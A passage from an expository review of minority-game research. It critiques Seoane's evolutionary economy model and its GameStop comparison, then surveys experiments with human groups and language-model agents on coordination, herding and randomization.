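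Fluctuations in population size increased abruptly once the number of games passed a threshold, a change that the average population does not show. The standard deviation was below 5% of the average with few games. Past the threshold, it rose to about 25% when each prize stayed fixed and about 15% when prizes grew logarithmically from a starting value of 50. In the sample runs with a fixed prize of 50, the threshold was between 60 and 80 games. Population size followed a bell curve around a single average below the threshold, but moved back and forth between two typical sizes above it.

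Seoane attributes the large fluctuations to the growing links between games. Each birth or death can change the winning side in many games, so choices that won for the parents may lose for their children. The simulations give this some support. Lowering the cost of having children or raising the mutation rate, both of which introduce new combinations of choices faster, made the large fluctuations start with fewer games.

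Seoane's argument that swings of 15 to 25% endanger the economy is more of an inference. A population that reaches zero can't recover, but even with swings of 25%, zero is four standard deviations below the average, and Seoane doesn't report how often populations in this regime died out. The average player could even be richer in this regime than in a stable economy.

Seoane also sees a sign of inequality, because the distributions of total wealth and wealth per head develop long tails. Sinha accepts this and finds "eerie parallels" with the world economy. But wealth per head is an average over all the players. If the plots show how it varied from round to round, as they appear to, the long tails mean that the economy had some unusually rich periods. The tails don't show how unequally the players shared the wealth at any one time.

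### Fixed costs and equal power

Sinha suspects that a consensus forms as the economy grows because the rigging cost stays constant. Seoane's analysis supports this, because only the ratios between the prize, the rigging cost and the cost of a child affect the outcome. A prize of 1,500 with costs of 5 and 50 is equivalent to a prize of 300 with the usual costs of 1 and 10, at which hardly anyone rigs. The move from an even split to a consensus therefore depends on prizes growing faster than the cost of rigging.

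Sinha also objects that every player has the same power to rig, and none of the checks that Seoane describes addresses this. Some variants made certain games cheaper to rig, but none gave some players more influence than others. Sinha adds that coordination can also help the weak, as when medieval merchant guilds threatened a joint embargo to stop local rulers from seizing their property.

The main patterns held when Seoane varied the cost per child from 5 to 20, the mutation rate from 0.05 to 0.30 and the population limit from 100 to 10,000. A consensus still formed when there were few games and plenty of wealth, and large fluctuations still appeared when there were many games. Raising the population limit delayed the fluctuations but didn't remove them. With a limit of 10,000, they could still reach 25% in economies that supported only about 100 players.

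Other variants replaced the population limit with a maximum lifespan, favored one side or the side that had won last, or let players choose which games to enter. Seoane reports the same patterns in all of them, but leaves the detailed results for most variants to future papers.

In all these variants, behavior spreads by inheritance. Seoane argues that players who learned from experience would spread successful behavior in much the same way, with the speed of learning taking the place of the cost of a child. That may be true of the cycles, but it's less convincing for the consensus, because a player who can learn can also notice that free riding earns more and stop paying.

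### The GameStop comparison

Seoane illustrates the model with the January 2021 surge in the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer. Hedge funds had bet against the company by selling borrowed shares, which they would later have to buy back. Users of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets bought the stock in large numbers, and the price rose by more than 1,500% in the two weeks to January 27.

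In Seoane's comparison, holding the stock and betting against it are the two sides of a game. Buying more shares is a way of paying to rig the game, because each purchase pushes the price up. When some trading apps stopped their customers from buying, they in effect rigged it for those betting against the stock.

The model fits these events only loosely. In the model, nobody pays to help the opposing side, whereas hedge funds that bought shares to limit their losses pushed the price up further. Real investors could also choose how much to spend and which stocks to trade. Seoane acknowledges these differences and writes that the model isn't designed to predict specific trends, so the comparison illustrates the model but doesn't test it. Seoane makes a stronger claim in *A research study at CSIC shows how an economy changes* (2021), a press release from Seoane's institute, CNB-CSIC, calling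 the model "readily useful to understand actual scenarios".

Later findings complicate parts of the story. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, hedge funds and others buying back shares accounted for only a small part of the trading, and positive sentiment about the stock mattered more (Fortune, 2021). Lawsuits over the trading restrictions were still open when Seoane wrote. In one of them, investors accused the trading app Robinhood of agreeing to freeze trades. A US appeals court upheld the dismissal of that case in June 2024, finding that the investors hadn't alleged harm to a relevant market (*Robinhood Wins as 11th Cir. Affirms ‘Meme Stock’ Suit Dismissal*, Bloomberg Law, 2024).

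Seoane suggests that making it easier to trade other stocks might have broken up the GameStop consensus more effectively than halting trades. Small investors were already buying shares in the cinema chain AMC and the technology firm BlackBerry, though on a much smaller scale. But in Seoane's variant with one dominant game, adding minor games strengthened the consensus in the main one.

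## Experiments with people and with language models

Economists were running minority games with human players by 2002, and researchers have since run them with language models. Coordination in these games means an even split. A good average score doesn't show how a group reached it, since players might be tossing coins, keeping to fixed sides or making moves that happen to cancel out.

### Fixed groups of five and nine

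Bottazzi and Devetag (2002), in *Coordination and self-organization in minority games*, had groups of five play together for 100 rounds. They varied how many past results players could see and whether players also saw what the others had chosen. In every treatment, groups on average had more winners per round than the roughly 1.56 expected if everyone chose by coin toss. The maximum possible was two.

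Showing players the others' choices did not significantly improve efficiency. Showing them more than the last result did seem to help, according to the 2007 version of the study, Bottazzi and Devetag's *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games*. Players' choices also depended more on their own earlier choices than on which side had won, whereas the physicists' response tables use only the record of winning sides.

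Kets adds that players who saw everyone's choices switched sides less, especially after a win. But this inertia can't fully explain the good results. The most efficient groups saw a history of intermediate length, and their choices had little connection with what they had just done. Bottazzi and Devetag conclude that players' rules adapted to one another.

In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, Chmura and Pitz (2006) had groups of nine choose between two roads 100 times. Players in six groups learned only whether they had won, and players in another six also learned how many people had taken each road. A player who chose by coin toss would win about 36.3 rounds, and an even split in every round would give each player 44.4 wins on average. Players averaged 37.4 wins in the first six groups and 40.8 in the other six. Converted to the scale used here, volatility was about 0.85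 in the first six groups and 0.48 in the others.

The head count probably helped because a player who knows only that they lost can't tell a 5–4 split, which needs no correction, from an 8–1 split, after which three or four people should move. A group of five has fewer possible splits, which may be why extra information helped Bottazzi and Devetag's players less.

In the best group, players averaged 43.3 wins, or 390 of a possible 400 for the group, so at most ten rounds did not split 5–4. Yet about 4.4 of the nine players still changed roads each round, nearly as many as if they had been tossing coins, so even this group had not settled into a pure equilibrium in which each player stays on one road. Most of the moves must have cancelled out. Every 5–4 split is a pure equilibrium, although Chmura and Pitz write that the game has none.

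In 11 of the 12 groups, players who changed roads more often tended to win less. Chmura and Pitz take this as a sign that switching to improve one's payoff doesn't work on average. Winning less could also lead players to switch more, since those who keep winning have less reason to switch.

A fuller report of the same experiment, Chmura, Pitz and Schreckenberg's *Minority Game* (2004), describes "direct" players, who changed roads after losing, and "contrarian" players, who changed after winning because they expected the losers to switch to the winning road. The direct habit was more common, especially in groups that saw the head count. Both habits also developed in a simulation of simple learners that started out identical and repeated whatever had been rewarded.

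### Giving people a way to randomize

People are poor at producing random sequences, which might explain why they don't choose as if tossing a coin. Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010) removed this difficulty in *The Minority of Three-Game*. In each of 50 rounds, 108 students each filled a virtual urn with 100 balls in any mix of X and Y, and a computer drew one ball as the student's choice. They played in threes with new partners each round, so nobody could settle into a fixed role. After each round they saw all three choices, and they could look up information about the previous five rounds.

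The average payoff was 0.254 points a round, compared with 0.25 for coin-tossing, and the average urn held 49 X balls. These averages are weak evidence of how individuals played, because random matching would also give an average payoff of 0.25 if half of a large pool always chose X and the other half always chose Y.

The contents of the urns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 balls. One participant put in 50 balls of each type in every round, while another alternated between 100 X balls and none. Coin-tossing best described only 24% of participants, and reinforcement learning, in which people favor choices that worked before, best described 29%. Most people therefore did not toss a fair coin, although the urn made it easy. They lost little by this, because neither X nor Y was much more popular overall.

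In *The Minority Game Unpacked*, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner (2011) replaced each player in the three-player game with a team of three people, so that team members had to discuss their strategy. In the published version, Devetag and colleagues (2014) attribute coordination to differing rules that evolved together rather than to equilibrium play. Kets reaches a similar view of the earlier experiments, in which groups did well on average but kept fluctuating in ways the coin-toss equilibrium doesn't explain.

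### Stronger and weaker models in one group

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked whether a better language model still has an advantage when many players use it. They mixed two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in groups of 11. Before each choice, an agent saw the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and payoffs, and its total score. It wrote up to three sentences of reasoning and then chose A or B. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chong and colleagues discarded the first 50.

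They compared the results with two benchmarks. Suppose that after a certain history 60% of the weaker agents go left, and that 80% of the stronger agents respond by going right. In a group of 100 with 25 stronger agents, 20 of those go right along with 30 of the weaker ones, so the sides are equal. With fewer stronger agents, right is the minority side and most of them win. If weaker agents choose their favored side with probability ½ + ε and stronger agents oppose it with probability q, the sides are equal when the share of stronger agents is

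$$f^*=\frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+2q-1}$$

Suppose there are 40 stronger agents. In the herding benchmark, they all still react in the same way, so 32 go right, where they form a majority with 24 weaker agents. The stronger agents lose an average of 0.6 points a round, while the weaker ones gain 0.2. In the sharing benchmark, the stronger agents divide themselves so that only 26 go right, the most that can do so without making that side the majority. They gain an average of 0.3 points a round, while the weaker agents lose 0.2. Both benchmarks have the same threshold, but beyond it the stronger agents do worse than the weaker ones under herding and better under sharing.

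Chong and colleagues used the runs with zero or one stronger agent to estimate ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737. These values give a threshold share of 14%. The table shows the stronger agents' edge, their average payoff per round minus the weaker agents' average. The predictions are for groups of 11.

| Stronger agents | Measured edge | Herding | Sharing | Shared rule that ignores the crowd | Measured edge with private random numbers |
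|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 | −0.24 |

The edge disappeared when stronger agents made up about 13% of the group, which is between one and two agents. This is close to the prediction, but with so little data the predicted threshold could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. The lone agent's edge is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13. That agent still lost 0.13 points a round, less than the roughly 0.25 that a player tossing a coin among 10 others would lose.

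With two or more stronger agents, the results are much closer to herding than to sharing, but they don't establish that the stronger model was predicting which way the weaker agents would lean. Its copies might merely share an arbitrary rule, such as going left after some histories and right after others. Six agents following the same rule form a majority of the 11 whichever side they choose, like a crowd of players using one response table. Chong and colleagues calculated that such a rule would produce a deficit of 0.28 with six stronger agents, nearly the same as herding. In the experiment, stronger agents went against the weaker agents' lean 54% of the time, compared with about 60% expected from herding and 50% from the arbitrary rule.

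When all 11 agents used the stronger model, volatility was 2.59, which corresponds to a typical split of about 8 to 3. An average of only 3.3 agents won each round, compared with about 4.1 when agents choose by tossing coins. When all 11 used the weaker model, volatility was 1.00 and their choices were uncorrelated. Agents running the same model therefore don't move together unless their choices also depend predictably on something they all see.

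The evidence comes from one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per condition. The deficit with six stronger agents is based on two runs, which gave 0.25 and 0.41.

### Private random numbers

Copies of a model could in principle avoid herding if each had its own source of randomness. In the herding benchmark, stronger agents can keep their advantage whatever their share of the group by sometimes replacing their choice with a coin toss, but they must do this more often as their number grows. At the estimated values of ε and q, the large-group formula implies that two stronger agents among 11 would need to toss coins about 26% of the time. Six would need to do so about 86% of the time, and so would follow the model's choice only about 14% of the time.

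To test this, Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number between 0 and 1 in each round and told the agents they could use or ignore it. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. Groups of stronger agents did not regain their edge, and the lone stronger agent lost its edge. The deficit with six stronger agents was smaller, at 0.24, but that is from a single run.

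The agents rarely used the random number as a coin flip, which would have meant playing A whenever it was below one half. The stronger model's choices matched that rule 58% of the time, which suggests that about a sixth of them followed the number. The weaker model mentioned the number in 88% of its explanations, but its choices matched the rule only 52% of the time. The experiment therefore tests what these models do with a random number better than it tests whether randomizing would help them.

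In one contrary result, 11 weaker agents with private numbers did better than coin-tossers, with a volatility of 0.67, so they can't simply have been using their numbers as coin tosses.

### Language models at the El Farol bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran the El Farol problem with three or four language-model agents for 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the bar's capacity and recent attendance, and were prompted to maximize their own payoff. With four agents and room for two, the bar was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds when the agents used larger models and in 53.8% when they used smaller ones. If each agent had gone to the bar with probability one half, which makes average attendance equal to capacity, it would have been overcrowded in 31.25% of rounds on average.

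That comparison understates how well the models did at the task they were given. An agent who stays home scores a point only if the bar is overcrowded, so the payoffs favor going more than half the time. Going and staying have equal expected payoffs when each of the other agents goes with probability 0.65, and the bar is then overcrowded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this selfish equilibrium, and the larger ones went well beyond it.

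With three agents and room for one, the payoffs match those of the three-player minority game, in which players who choose by tossing a coin overcrowd the bar half the time. Mori and Johnson note that their safety benchmark differs from the choice that produces the most winners. They also note that the larger and smaller models differed in their prompts and in how the experiment added randomness, so size may not explain the gap.

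The prompts had large effects. In the three-agent game, agents overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds when told they were cautious and in 89% when told they were optimistic. A related study, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), used seven agents and 500 rounds. Its models had at most 410 million parameters, and a separate adjustable number helped turn their output into choices, so the study is weak evidence about how larger models reason.

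Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a map with a bar. The agents could move around and message others nearby, but had no task or payoffs. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above 12. Agents inside chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded.

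Some agents took on roles. In one run, a few never entered the bar, and one repeatedly left it to make room for others. All 20 used the same model and instructions, but they started in different places and built up different memories, which allowed their behavior to diverge. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, agents no longer gathered in groups before going in. The agents weren't playing for points, so the study can't show whether they reached an equilibrium.

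### Copies that must choose differently

Simpler tests leave out the repeated game. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a color or a month. In one condition, players earned a reward only if their answer differed from a partner's. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for pairs of copies of the same model. Individual models ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma3-27B.

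The incentive did reduce agreement between copies, which was 58% when nothing depended on it. The models often reasoned correctly in writing that they should pick something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, gave them personas or raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. It also fell when models listed many valid answers and then picked one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference.

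In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues always told the 13 language models they tested that the other players were running the same model. They scored joint outcomes from −1 (the worst) to 1 (the best), with 0 as an equilibrium benchmark. In two-player games that rewarded players for choosing differently, several models with downloadable weights scored below −0.5, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

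That high score is puzzling if the copies had no way to tell themselves apart. Two copies that see the same prompt and choose independently between two sides can differ at most half the time, which happens when each picks either side with equal probability. To do much better, they need some difference in what they see. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, and those labels could have provided the difference, but they also write that no player index was available to break the tie.

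### What people and models have in common

The table puts the repeated minority games on one scale. The winner counts for people and models follow from the reported average payoffs.

| Players | Information | Winners per round | Coin-tossers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, new partners each round | All three choices | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 people | Own result | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4 |
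| 9 people | Own result and head count | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 11 copies of the weaker model | Last three results | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 11 copies of the stronger model | Last three results | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5 |

People and the weaker model both came close to the coin-toss level when they knew little more than who had won, but neither average shows that individuals were tossing coins. Many of the people followed habits that differed enough to offset one another. The stronger model's copies followed a more predictable rule, but all of them followed largely the same one.

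Group size is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups of nine people and the groups of 11 models, since players tossing coins would win 36% of rounds in a group of nine and 38% in a group of 11. Group size matters more in Mori and Johnson's groups of three and four, where one agent's choice often decides whether the bar is overcrowded.

Memory could be a larger factor. People could remember all 100 rounds, while Chong and colleagues' agents received only three rounds and a running score. With so little history, it is hard to keep up a role or notice that a habit has stopped working. None of the models in these minority games were given a head count either, which was the information that helped the groups of nine people most. The identical learners in Chmura, Pitz and Schreckenberg's simulation did come to behave differently from one another over 100 rounds, but each kept a running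 total of its earnings from each habit.
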